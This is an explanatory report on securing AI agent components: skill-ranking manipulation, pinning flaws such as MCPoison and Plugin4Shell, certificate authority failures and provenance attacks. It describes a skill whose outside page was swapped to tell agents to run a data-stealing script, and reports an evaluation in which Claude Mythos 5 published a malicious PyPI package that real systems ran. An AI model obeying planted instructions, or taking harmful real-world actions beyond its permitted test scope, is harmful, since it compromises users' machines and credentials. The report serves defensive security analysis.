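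An attacker first has to get the skill in front of the agent. Many marketplaces rank skills with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A skill scores higher the closer its numbers are to those of the user's query. The researchers used a program to find short strings of words that would raise this score, and added them to SKILL.md. The additions were only about 1% of an average file, but the altered version outscored the original 86% of the time with an OpenAI embedding model. It ranked in the top ten against the 20 skills in its category in 80% of cases.

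Popularity should make such tricks harder, so Saha and colleagues also used a scoring formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because the score uses the logarithm of downloads, going from 1,000 to 10,000 downloads adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A large lead in downloads therefore becomes a modest lead in score, which a better match in meaning can overcome. Altered skills with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Against newly published skills, altered skills with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after an hour, once the others had begun to gain users.

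A component's author has considerable influence over whether an agent picks it, even without changing any of the code. This doesn't mean that agents prefer malicious skills, since honest authors can write persuasive descriptions too, and the variants in the choice experiment weren't harmful.

### Do agents consider the publisher?

A careful person choosing between two similar skills might ask who made them. Saha and colleagues varied the description but left out the publisher, so their experiment can't show whether a trusted name would have outweighed a persuasive description. A direct test would attribute the same code and description to a famous company, an unknown account or a lookalike of that company, and count how often the agent chose each.

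The other experiments give some indirect evidence. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a Walmart tool server from an account with no evident connection to Walmart. Claude Code accepted a brand-new repository because its name matched. Claude did reject one of the FakeGit repositories, but Island attributes the refusal to suspicious contents and doesn't mention the publisher. None of these tests asked the agent to check who the publisher was, and an agent told to do so might do better.

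An agent often has little evidence of who a component comes from. Skill authors write the names and descriptions that appear in its system prompt, and if the client doesn't also show the publisher's identity, the agent can't take it into account.

Adding a publisher's name to the text isn't enough, because anyone can begin a description with "Official skill from" and a famous company's name. The most prolific attacker in Liu's study impersonated 85 brands. The client should therefore check the publisher's identity with ordinary software, compare it with a stored record and give the model the result separately from anything the author wrote. The model can still judge whether the skill suits the task, but the description can't change the result of the identity check.

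### Which identifiers hold up?

That check needs something to compare. The table sets out how five common identifiers fare against takeover, imitation and invention.

| Identifier | Can someone else acquire it? | Is it easy to imitate or invent? | Does it stay the same after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | Yes, after a renaming or deletion, unless the platform retires the name | Yes | Yes |
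| Domain name | Yes, if the owner stops renewing it | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent account number | Only by taking over the account, if the platform never reuses numbers | A lookalike account has a different number, but few people would notice | Yes |
| Public key | Only by obtaining the matching private key | A false key looks as plausible to a person as the real one, but software can tell them apart | Yes, until the publisher replaces it |
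| Content hash | No, because it belongs to a file and has no owner | Nobody can practically make a different file that matches | No |

Account names are the weakest of these, although people use them most. Domain names, such as the address of a remote tool server, have similar faults. The owner has to keep renewing the registration, and if it lapses, a stranger can register the name. A domain tends to be more reliable for a large company than for a hobbyist's abandoned project, because the company is unlikely to let its main domain lapse and many customers already know it.

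An account number can show an agent that a username has a new owner. GitHub gives every account a number that stays the same when its owner changes the username, so a stranger who registers "alice" after Alice gives it up gets a different number. An agent that had stored Alice's number could refuse the stranger's files even though the address was identical. The check fails if a thief gets into Alice's account, as with the 20 repositories altered using a stolen token, because the number is still correct. It also raises a false alarm when Alice hands her project to an honest successor.

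A signing key doesn't depend on the hosting platform in this way. Someone who takes over Alice's account, or only the name, can't sign as her without her private key. But Alice has to look after that key, and if she loses it, her users need some other way to tell whether a new key is really hers.

A hash is the most exact identifier, because it specifies the files themselves. If attackers copy a project's history unchanged, as Orchid's attackers appear to have done, the old commits keep their hashes and the attackers' extra commit gets a new one. A user who asked for the developer's last genuine commit by its hash would get the same files from the copy as from the original. This works only if the agent confirms it has loaded the commit it asked for, which AIR says four major coding agents failed to do. An honest update also changes the hash, so someone has to decide whether to accept each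 new version.

Agents still need names to find components, but a sensible agent would then record the account number, key or hash to recognise the component later. Marketplaces can do part of this for everyone by keeping their own copies of the files, as Holzbauer and colleagues recommended to skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

But if an agent invents an owner and stores that stranger's key, it will keep trusting the wrong source. The first time it fetches a component, it needs the full address from a reliable source, such as the user or the publisher's own website. If it has only a project's name, it should look up the owner and show the result to the user before it downloads anything. Island advises companies to go further by having their agents choose from a catalogue of reviewed components, and not to treat a listing in a public registry as evidence that a component is legitimate.

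## Does trusting the first version seen protect an agent?

In trust on first use, an agent records a component's account number, key or hash at installation and compares it again later. This protects against a component that starts out harmless and then changes. How well it works depends on whether the first version was good, what the agent recorded, and what happens when the record no longer matches.

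### How SSH recognises a computer

On the first connection, an SSH server sends its public key and signs fresh data to prove that it holds the matching private key. After the user types "yes" to accept the key's fingerprint, the SSH program saves the server's name and key on the user's computer. On every later connection, it compares the saved key with the one the server sends. If they differ, it warns that someone may be intercepting the connection and, by default, refuses to connect until the user removes the saved key.

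This guarantees that whoever answers today holds the same private key as whoever answered the first time, but not that the first answer came from the right computer. If an attacker intercepted the first connection, the program saved the attacker's key, and the warning will appear when the real server answers.

Recording the first key a program sees is still worthwhile. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of intercepting any one connection (an invented figure). Over 1,000 connections, a user whose program keeps no record has a 9.5% chance of being intercepted at least once. With a record, the attacker has to intercept the first connection, so the chance falls to 0.01%, provided that the user checks any later warning before accepting a new key.

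### Do people check fingerprints?

Most users don't verify SSH keys, according to security researcher Peter Gutmann's 2011 article *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* They often have nothing to check a key's fingerprint against. Server owners can publish fingerprints in the domain name system, the internet's address book, but in 2022 Sebastian Neef and Nils Wisiol found such records for only about one domain in 10,000. More than half of those lacked the signatures that would stop an attacker from forging them.

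There are few good measurements of SSH users, so most of the numbers come from similar software. Messaging apps such as Signal also accept a contact's key on first use and report later changes. In a 2016 study, Svenja Schröder and colleagues intercepted the Signal conversations of 28 computer science students, and 21 of them failed to verify the other person's key correctly. Elham Vaziripour and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to make sure nobody was listening in on their chats. Only 14% found and completed the app's key check, but 79% did after an explanation of why it mattered.

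People who do compare fingerprints make mistakes. Sergej Dechand and colleagues (2016) gave 1,047 participants pairs of fingerprints, some of which differed slightly, as they might if an attacker had searched for a lookalike key. Participants missed about 10% of the differences when the fingerprints were strings of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), but about 3% when software turned them into sentences.

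Warnings about a changed key do better than that, though how much better depends on their design. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) found that when browsers warned of a problem with a site's certificate, Firefox users continued to the site a third of the time and Chrome users 70% of the time. SSH's refusal to connect is probably harder to ignore than either browser's warning, but the user can get past it by deleting one line from a file.

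People have some reason to ignore these warnings, since most changes are legitimate. In March 2023 GitHub replaced one of its SSH host keys because the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository. Users who had saved the old key got the same warning that an attack would have produced. GitHub published the new fingerprint on its website, so careful users could check it, but they had to trust the certificate authorities that vouch for the website.

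### What changes when an agent does the remembering

For agents, approving a tool server once or pinning a plugin is the equivalent of typing "yes". Some of the human weaknesses disappear because a program can compare two 64-character hashes without error, no matter how many times it repeats the check.

The choice of what to record matters more for agents than for SSH. A host key identifies a computer, and its owner can change everything on that computer without setting off a warning. Recording a publisher's key or account number also gives no warning when the publisher changes the files, but recording a hash of the files does. Some software tries to strengthen the first contact as well. The programming language Go, for example, has a public database of hashes that lets users compare their copy with everyone else's.

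SSH keys also change rarely, perhaps once in several years, whereas a popular plugin may change every week. Users asked to approve every change would soon click "yes" out of habit, but an agent that never asked would let strangers change its plugins without the user's approval. Agents in 2025 and 2026 tended to ask once, and researchers found several ways for a component to change after that.

### When the approval covers only a name

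Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A project opened in Cursor can contain a configuration file that lists tool servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. In 2025, Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name and did not check the command again. They called the flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136).

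Cursor tied approval of a tool server to the server's name and did not check whether its command had changed. If one developer on a shared project added a server with a harmless command and the others approved it, that developer, or someone who had stolen the developer's account, could later replace the command with a malicious one and keep the server's name. Cursor would then run the new command each time a colleague opened the project, without asking again.

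Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, released at the end of July 2025, by requiring a new approval after any change to the configuration. But the configured command often just downloads and runs a named package. If the command doesn't specify a version, the package can change while the approved text stays the same. A user who wants the approval to cover the code has to include a version or hash in the command.

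Users can also approve a first version without seeing all of it. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw in how Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, installed tool servers from links. In its example, the installation window showed five fields, but the editor saved five more that could make the server run an attacker's code the next time it started. Comparing later versions with all ten saved fields would not have caught the attack, because the hidden fields were already in the version the user approved. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which affected versions before 1.119.1.

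### When the approved file points somewhere else

AIR's test skill, which borrowed the reputation of a repository with 36,000 stars, never changed after people installed it, so a hash of its files would have matched on every check. The skill, called brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, went through the skill's instructions line by line. They tell the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's programming kit first, treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it is missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new product that changes often. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

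At first that address led to the real documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, examined the files in the package and passed them. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR, which is how AIR got its figure of roughly 26,000 agents.

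Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that figure, but the method is better supported. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, got past the same kind of scanners, and according to The Hacker News, criminals had been hosting their payloads on outside pages for months.

Pinning fails here because it covers only the skill's files, which the user accepted. The agent then accepted a web page from a separate source on first contact and kept no record of what it contained. An agent could save a hash of the page and raise an alarm when it changed, but documentation changes so often that most alarms would be false. It would be more practical for the skill's author to copy the instructions into the skill, where the skill's hash covers them. If a skill must rely on an outside page, the agent can still read it for information, but should ask the user before installing anything the page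 recommends.

### When the agent doesn't check the pin

Pinning a plugin to one commit should avoid the problem that Check Point found in Cursor, because a commit's hash identifies its exact contents. A reviewer reads the code at that commit, the marketplace records the hash, and every user should then get that same code. In September 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents did not ensure that users got the reviewed code, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell.

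Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned commit from Git, but none checked that the files they received came from it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different files, and the agent would install them and report that it had installed the pinned commit. This is as if SSH saved a server's key on the first connection, then relied on the server to report whether the key had changed.

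The missing check takes about one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent works out which commit they belong to and stops if it isn't the pinned one. The check has to run in the agent, on the user's machine, so a marketplace could not supply it even if it reviewed and pinned its plugins perfectly.

The attacker needs control of the repository, whether as a dishonest author or through a stolen account or a name takeover like those in AIR's SkillJacking research. Trent points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious after installation without the victim doing anything.

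AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but the number at real risk was probably much smaller. According to AIR, a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub doesn't allow the trick that the attack depends on. A large share of plugins are hosted there. This restriction would not have helped users of Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different version of the fault.

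AIR told all four companies in June 2026. Their responses differed a good deal:

| Agent | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, in version 2.1.179, released in June 2026 |
| Codex | Yes, in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | No, and Google doesn't plan one because it is retiring the product |

OpenAI's list of changes for Codex includes the new check. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 cover dropped connections, scrolling and loading speed, but not pins, so a user who read them before updating Claude Code would have had no reason to hurry. By late September none of the companies had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that many firms use to decide which updates are urgent.

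### Checking the files themselves

A stricter design hashes the files on the user's disk, so it doesn't matter how they got there. In *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That*, Samy proposes a format called Seal for this. After reviewing a plugin, the user records a list of its files with the SHA-256 hash of each. Before loading the plugin each time, the agent hashes the files again and blocks or flags the plugin if anyone has changed, added or removed a file.

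A check like this would have caught Plugin4Shell if the list came from the files the reviewer read. It would also have caught the swapped command in Cursor if the list included the configuration file. It would have missed AIR's test skill, and Samy states that the check can't show whether the plugin was safe when the user first reviewed it.

Seal keeps the list in the project's own repository so that a whole team can share it. This is a weakness, because a colleague with permission to change the plugin may also have permission to change the list, and could alter both at once. Reviewers might notice the new hashes, but one 64-character string looks much like another. SSH avoids this by storing keys on each user's own machine. A team could share the list and still have this protection if each agent kept a private copy and asked its user about any difference.

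None of this works for a remote tool server, because the agent has no files to hash.

### Every update is another first contact

Pinning an exact version blocks both bad and good updates. The postmark-mcp case shows why people would want to block the bad ones. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email, and postmark-mcp was a tool server that let agents send messages through it. Someone with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm. According to Koi Security, which exposed it in September 2025, the first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal messages.

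Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were using the server. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads led to real use, so the true number could be very different. The developer removed the package from npm after the discovery, but that didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

Pinning version 1.0.15 by its hash would have kept a user safe, but recording only the publisher's identity would not have, because the same account published every version. Despite its fifteen good releases, the package seems to have been only two days old when the malicious version appeared, and an attacker can produce a series of small, harmless releases in an afternoon.

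But a user who never updates anything keeps all the flaws that later versions fix. Vaughan (2026), in *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary*, cites Backslash Security's count of twelve security-relevant fixes in seven weeks of Codex releases, or roughly one every four days. Those fixes were to the agent rather than to a component, and a small skill with no scripts may never need one. A plugin with several tool servers is more like the agent, since it contains a lot of code and handles input from strangers.

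Plugin4Shell complicates the dilemma, because pins on plugins worked only for users who had updated the agent. Someone who froze the agent along with its plugins would have kept the flaw that made the pins ineffective. It seems reasonable to treat the agent and its plugins differently. The agent comes from one large company that the user already depends on, and fixes to it are frequent and important. The plugins come from many publishers, most of whom have little to lose.

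A rough calculation shows how the risk from updates builds up. If a component has a 0.33% chance of being malicious at the start, which is ESET's figure, and each update has an invented 0.1% chance of turning it malicious, a user who accepts 50 updates without looking has a total risk of 1 − 0.9967 × 0.999^50, or about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the updates. A user who refuses every update stays at a 0.33% risk of malice but faces a growing risk from unrepaired flaws. Nobody has good figures for that second risk in agent components, so it is hard to say which policy is safer.

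### Does it help to wait?

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, is a compromise between these two policies. The user accepts updates only after they have been public for some days, hoping that someone else will find anything malicious first. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added a setting for this in September 2025.

The best-known evidence comes from the security engineer William Woodruff, who looked at ten attacks on open-source software in a November 2025 essay, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. In eight of them, less than a week passed between the release of the malicious version and its discovery or removal, so a seven-day wait would have protected users. If waiting also prevented 80% of the attacks in the calculation above, it would cut the risk per update from 0.1% to 0.02% and the total risk from 5.2% to about 1.3%.

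Ten cases is a small sample, and Woodruff chose them because they were well known. Attacks that nobody has discovered yet can't appear on such a list, and a short wait doesn't stop them. The backdoor in xz, a compression program on most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was public for about eight days before Koi's report, so a seven-day wait would have been slightly too short, but a two-week wait would have worked.

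More recent cases suggest that detection is often faster than that. Wordfence (2026), a WordPress security company, says its AI agent found a backdoor in a video plugin with about 20,000 active installations less than two hours after someone added the backdoor. The company is describing its own product's success, and its account doesn't cover backdoors the product missed. Users are also protected only once the warning reaches them or the registry removes the update, which can take longer than finding the problem.

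Trent describes a security evaluation in which the isolation failed and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, mistaking the real environment for a simulation. PyPI removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have protected any of those systems that could wait that long. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, and the package stole credentials from it. Someone has to check new releases early, and whoever does needs to run them where there is nothing to steal.

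One objection is that waiting works only if other people don't wait. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor because he was running a test version of Linux and noticed that SSH logins were taking half a second longer than usual. If everyone had waited a month, he might have found it a month later. The objection is weaker where companies catch attacks by scanning every new release, because they start when the release appears and don't depend on victims. That happened in Wordfence's case and apparently in several of Woodruff's. Finding problems in skills would still depend more on early users, because the best scanner in Xiong and Zhang's test missed 39% of what human reviewers objected to.

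Attackers can also adapt by writing a malicious update that does nothing for its first two weeks. Liu and colleagues found dormant triggers in most of their unconfirmed candidates, which shows that skill authors already know how to write code that waits for a condition. Waiting to install an update also doesn't protect against changes to a page outside the component, like the one AIR swapped, because the page has no release date to count from.

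The delay applies to repairs too. At the rate of fixes that Vaughan reports for Codex, a user who always waited a week would on average be missing one or two published fixes at any time. Security fixes could skip the wait, but this exemption is safer if it depends on an advisory from someone other than the publisher. Attackers can describe a malicious update as an urgent fix, and an exemption based on release notes would have missed Anthropic's repair for Plugin4Shell, which the notes didn't mention. For most skills and plugins, a wait of one to two weeks seems worthwhile, since few of them need repairs that urgently. The case for waiting is much weaker for the agent itself and for any component exposed to strangers' input all day.

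## How often have certificate authorities and code signing failed?

With trust on first use, an agent can't tell whether the first version it sees comes from the right publisher. Certificate authorities can help because they check identities in advance, but users then depend on them. Several authorities have been careless, and at least one suffered a disastrous break-in.

### From a root to a signed file

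A certificate is a file containing a name, a public key and the signature of the authority that issued it. When a customer opens their bank's website, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which comes in another certificate, signed by a key further up the chain. The chain ends at a root certificate in the root store, the collection of root certificates that the maker of the browser or operating system has already put on the user's device.

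Signed software adds one more link to the chain, the signature on the file. The user's computer checks that signature against the publisher's certificate, then follows the chain from that certificate to a root.

Browsers accept a certificate chain that ends at any root in their store. However carefully a bank chooses its authority, a certificate for its address from any of the others works equally well. Website owners can publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them, but the authorities have to check the list themselves, and an attacker who controls one can ignore it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) points out that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

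Suppose a root store contains 150 authorities, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a serious lapse:

P(at least one lapse) = 1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 0.139

If each of 150 certificate authorities had a 0.1% chance of a lapse each year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 14% a year, or 78% over ten years. With only ten equally careful authorities, it would be about 1% a year. The 0.1% is invented, and real lapses aren't fully independent, because authorities share some software and habits. Still, a long list of mostly reliable authorities can be fairly unreliable as a whole. An agent that accepted any publisher verified by any of 150 marketplaces would have the same problem.

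### Four authorities that failed

The worst known case is DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. In July 2011 an attacker who had broken into its systems issued a false certificate for Google's websites. The security company Fox-IT later counted at least 531 false certificates. Someone used the Google one to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that same month but didn't tell the browser makers or the public.

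A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack at the end of August, after Chrome rejected the false certificate. Google had built a list of its own keys into Chrome, so the browser didn't have to rely on DigiNotar's certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

Removing Symantec took much longer. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued test certificates for google.com without permission. In 2017 Google said that Symantec and its partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks. Symantec disputed this and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

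The removal was slow partly because Symantec was so big. In 2015 it had issued around 30% of valid certificates, and rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. An agent marketplace that most users relied on could become similarly hard to drop.

Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that November, citing six years of rule violations and unkept promises to improve. Nobody had shown that an attacker had exploited the violations. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working, so its customers had time to switch.

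The 2025 case involves Fina, a Croatian authority that issued 12 certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. That address belongs to a Cloudflare service that devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Anyone who had one of the certificates and its private key might have been able to impersonate the service if they could intercept a user's traffic. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Windows accepted Fina's certificates by default, while Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not.

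Of these four, only DigiNotar's failure led to known attacks on users. Browser makers removed Symantec and Entrust mainly because they were unreliable at issuing certificates, before anyone showed that users had been harmed.

### What public logs changed

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks because only DigiNotar had a list of what it had issued. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up certificates. Many browsers now refuse a certificate without signed timestamps from at least two logs, so an attacker who wants a false certificate to work in those browsers has to disclose it.

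The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't change or delete them without detection. A log computes a hash for each certificate, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. Changing any old certificate would change that final hash, and outsiders who had saved it would notice. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes one hash for each round of pairing, so about 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion certificates.

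Google found Symantec's test certificates through these logs. Fina's were in the logs too, but Cloudflare overlooked them for a year and a half, even though it runs logs and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters were too crude for the number of names it manages, and it had never enabled alerts for some of its domains because the monitoring produced so many irrelevant alerts.

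Two people then reported the problem to Cloudflare privately, but its staff misjudged both reports. They began to investigate only after Zhang (2025) publicly noted in *Incident Report*, on 3 September 2025, that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked those the next day. A false certificate in a public log keeps working until someone notices it and acts.

Another reason Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky is that programs that look up website addresses mostly don't require proof that a certificate was logged. An attacker targeting them could have left the certificate out of the logs.

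The programming language Go applies the same idea to code. Since 2019, its tools have checked public packages against a checksum database by default. The first time anyone requests a version, the database records its hash in a public log, and every later user's copy has to match. This is trust on first use, but shared by all users. It stops a publisher from sending one victim a different file from everyone else's, which is more or less what Plugin4Shell allowed the owner of a plugin's repository to do.

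The database doesn't check whether the first version is safe. In February 2025, Kirill Boychenko of the security company Socket described an attacker who had published a malicious lookalike of BoltDB, a popular database package, in 2021. Once Go's servers had stored a copy, the attacker changed the version tag on GitHub to point to clean code. People who inspected the project on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while Go's tools kept delivering the malicious copy, with a matching hash, for more than three years.

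### Malware with valid signatures

A certificate authority can automatically check whether someone controls a website's address. Code-signing certificates usually name a company, whose identity is harder to verify, and this gives attackers more options. Attackers can steal a software maker's private key, apply for a certificate in the name of a real company that doesn't make software, or get a legitimate company to sign something the attackers control.

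In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 signed malicious Windows programs and found that 189 of the signatures were valid. Attackers had made these using 111 certificates, of which certificate authorities had revoked only 27. Windows generally still accepts a signature after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the program was signed before then, so programs signed with the other 84 certificates could have been accepted for years. The researchers looked specifically for abused certificates, so their figures don't show how much malware is signed.

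Even a signature that doesn't match the file can help an attacker. When researchers copied genuine signatures onto well-known ransomware, some antivirus products stopped detecting it.

Attackers were still getting valid signatures in 2025. That October, Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that a criminal group had used to sign malware, including fake installers for Microsoft's meeting software, Teams. The group had obtained the signatures from several services, including Microsoft's own.

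Other attackers needed no certificate of their own. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), an essay by a former manager of Microsoft's signing system, describes two campaigns against River Financial's customers. Both used genuine remote-support programs. One program, ConnectWise's ScreenConnect, kept its settings in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so attackers could change the server it connected to and Windows would still display it as ConnectWise's signed software.

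In the other campaign, attackers signed up for a free trial with Atera, which gives each customer a signed installer tied to their account. They presented the installer to victims as a "River desktop app". Atera's signature was genuine, but the attackers could control the victim's computer through their trial account.

ConnectWise may have chosen the design for convenience, since one signed file could serve every customer. That explanation is as plausible as the essay's accusation that the company deliberately borrowed a technique from malware. For agents, the gap in what the signature covers matters more than the intent. A signed plugin that reads its settings from an unsigned file has the same weakness, and so does a signed skill that takes instructions from a web page, as AIR's test skill did.

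### Following one signed release

Long-lived private keys are a burden for honest publishers, who can lose them or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces them with keys that exist for only a few minutes. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how this works for an agent card, a file in which one AI agent describes itself to others. A release of a package or plugin can go through the same steps:

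1. The developer's build workflow, a script that GitHub runs, obtains a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow.
2. The workflow creates a new key pair and presents the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow and expires within minutes.
3. The workflow signs the card together with a provenance attestation, which lists the repository, the exact commit and the workflow that produced it.
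4. Rekor, a public append-only log, records the signature, the certificate and the attestation.
5. The workflow discards the private key.

Later, the software that manages the agents checks the signature against Fulcio's certificate. It also checks that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow, and that Rekor has a record of the signing. The name check matters most, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own repository. An agent that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept a component signed by a stranger.

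To keep older agents working, Red Hat's software doesn't block unsigned cards, even in strict mode. That is reasonable during a transition, but in the meantime someone who can replace a stored card can leave the signature off.

Both npm and PyPI support a related system called trusted publishing. The registry accepts new versions from a named build workflow, so the maintainer no longer needs a long-lived upload token. PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool also get attestations by default, as Sigstore explained when the feature became generally available. This makes signing easy for small publishers, who would probably never have managed keys properly.

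OpenSSF Model Signing does something similar for AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. One signature covers a model of any size, and changing a single weight makes the check fail. The tool works equally well for an adapter, but a signature on weights doesn't show how the model will behave.

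### When attackers take over a genuine publisher

All these tools treat whoever controls a publisher's account or build system as the publisher. In September 2025, a phishing email led an npm package maintainer to a fake npm website. Attackers then used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week.

Stolen upload tokens cause similar problems. The developers of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models from many companies, checked their builds with a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers compromised Trivy, used it to obtain LiteLLM's PyPI token, and on 24 March 2026 published versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)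 gives the time as about 40 minutes, but PyPI has the server records and a detailed timeline.

A week later, attackers used a maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million weekly downloads (Willison, 2026). The project had released its previous version through trusted publishing. The attackers skipped that process and uploaded their versions directly, so the malicious files had no provenance attestation (Datadog Security Labs, 2026). A user could have noticed the missing attestation, but according to VentureBeat (2026), no check rejected a version for lacking provenance that earlier ones had.

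Uploads like these would fail if every project used trusted publishing and every user required provenance. But attackers have already evaded such checks by getting the publisher's own workflow to build and sign the malware.

SLSA (2026), the group behind a widely used framework for judging build security, describes how attackers published 84 malicious versions in the TanStack attack of May 2026. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran their code before anyone had approved it. That code planted malicious files in a cache that GitHub keeps to make later builds faster. When TanStack's real release workflow loaded the cache, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious versions.

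The resulting attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, and nobody could have distinguished them from genuine ones. Several reports said the attestations met Level 3 of the SLSA framework, which requires a build system to keep builds from affecting one another and to keep signing secrets inaccessible to them. The SLSA project disagrees and rates npm's provenance at Level 2, which requires neither. A Level 3 system would have blocked the planted cache. The project has a reputation to defend, but its argument follows from requirements that already existed.

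Level 3 wouldn't have helped against the attackers who published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages in June 2026, because they controlled a real developer's account. They got in through a malicious code editor extension, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Red Hat says none of its products shipped with the affected versions.

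The project's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attackers created temporary branches and put a fake release workflow in them. npm accepted the uploads because it checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, as BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains. A project can restrict the branch through an optional GitHub setting, but this one apparently hadn't used it. One attestation recorded that the build came from a branch called oidc-61fff775, which had existed for about a second, but nobody was checking that field.

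The attackers also planted a settings file in some of the project's branches. The file would make Claude Code run their script when a developer started a session there. Removing the bad packages from npm did not remove those files.

A month later, attackers used a bot's account to push changes to AsyncAPI, a set of developer tools. The project's own workflows then published five malicious versions with valid attestations. Microsoft (2026) links the attack to a workflow flaw much like TanStack's, although the surviving records don't show exactly how the attackers got the bot's credentials. Someone had demonstrated the flaw in April, and a proposed fix had been waiting for review since May.

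The case closest to this report's subject is an attack on dforge-mcp, a tool server on npm. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September 2026, someone used the maintainer's account to rewrite the release workflow so that it would publish without supervision. The resulting version let the attackers run commands on the computer of anyone who started the server. It had valid provenance and was the latest version for 36 minutes. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, and said that every action it reported was authorised but taken with a stolen key.

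| Package | Date | How the attackers published | Did the malicious versions have valid provenance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics (image recognition) | December 2024 | Tampered build cache, then a stolen token | Yes for the first two, no for the last two |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Stolen token | No |
| Axios | March 2026 | Maintainer's npm account | No |
| TanStack | May 2026 | Tampered build cache | Yes |
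| Red Hat's cloud packages | June 2026 | Developer's GitHub account | Yes |
| AsyncAPI | July 2026 | Automated helper's account | Yes |
| dforge-mcp | September 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account | Yes |

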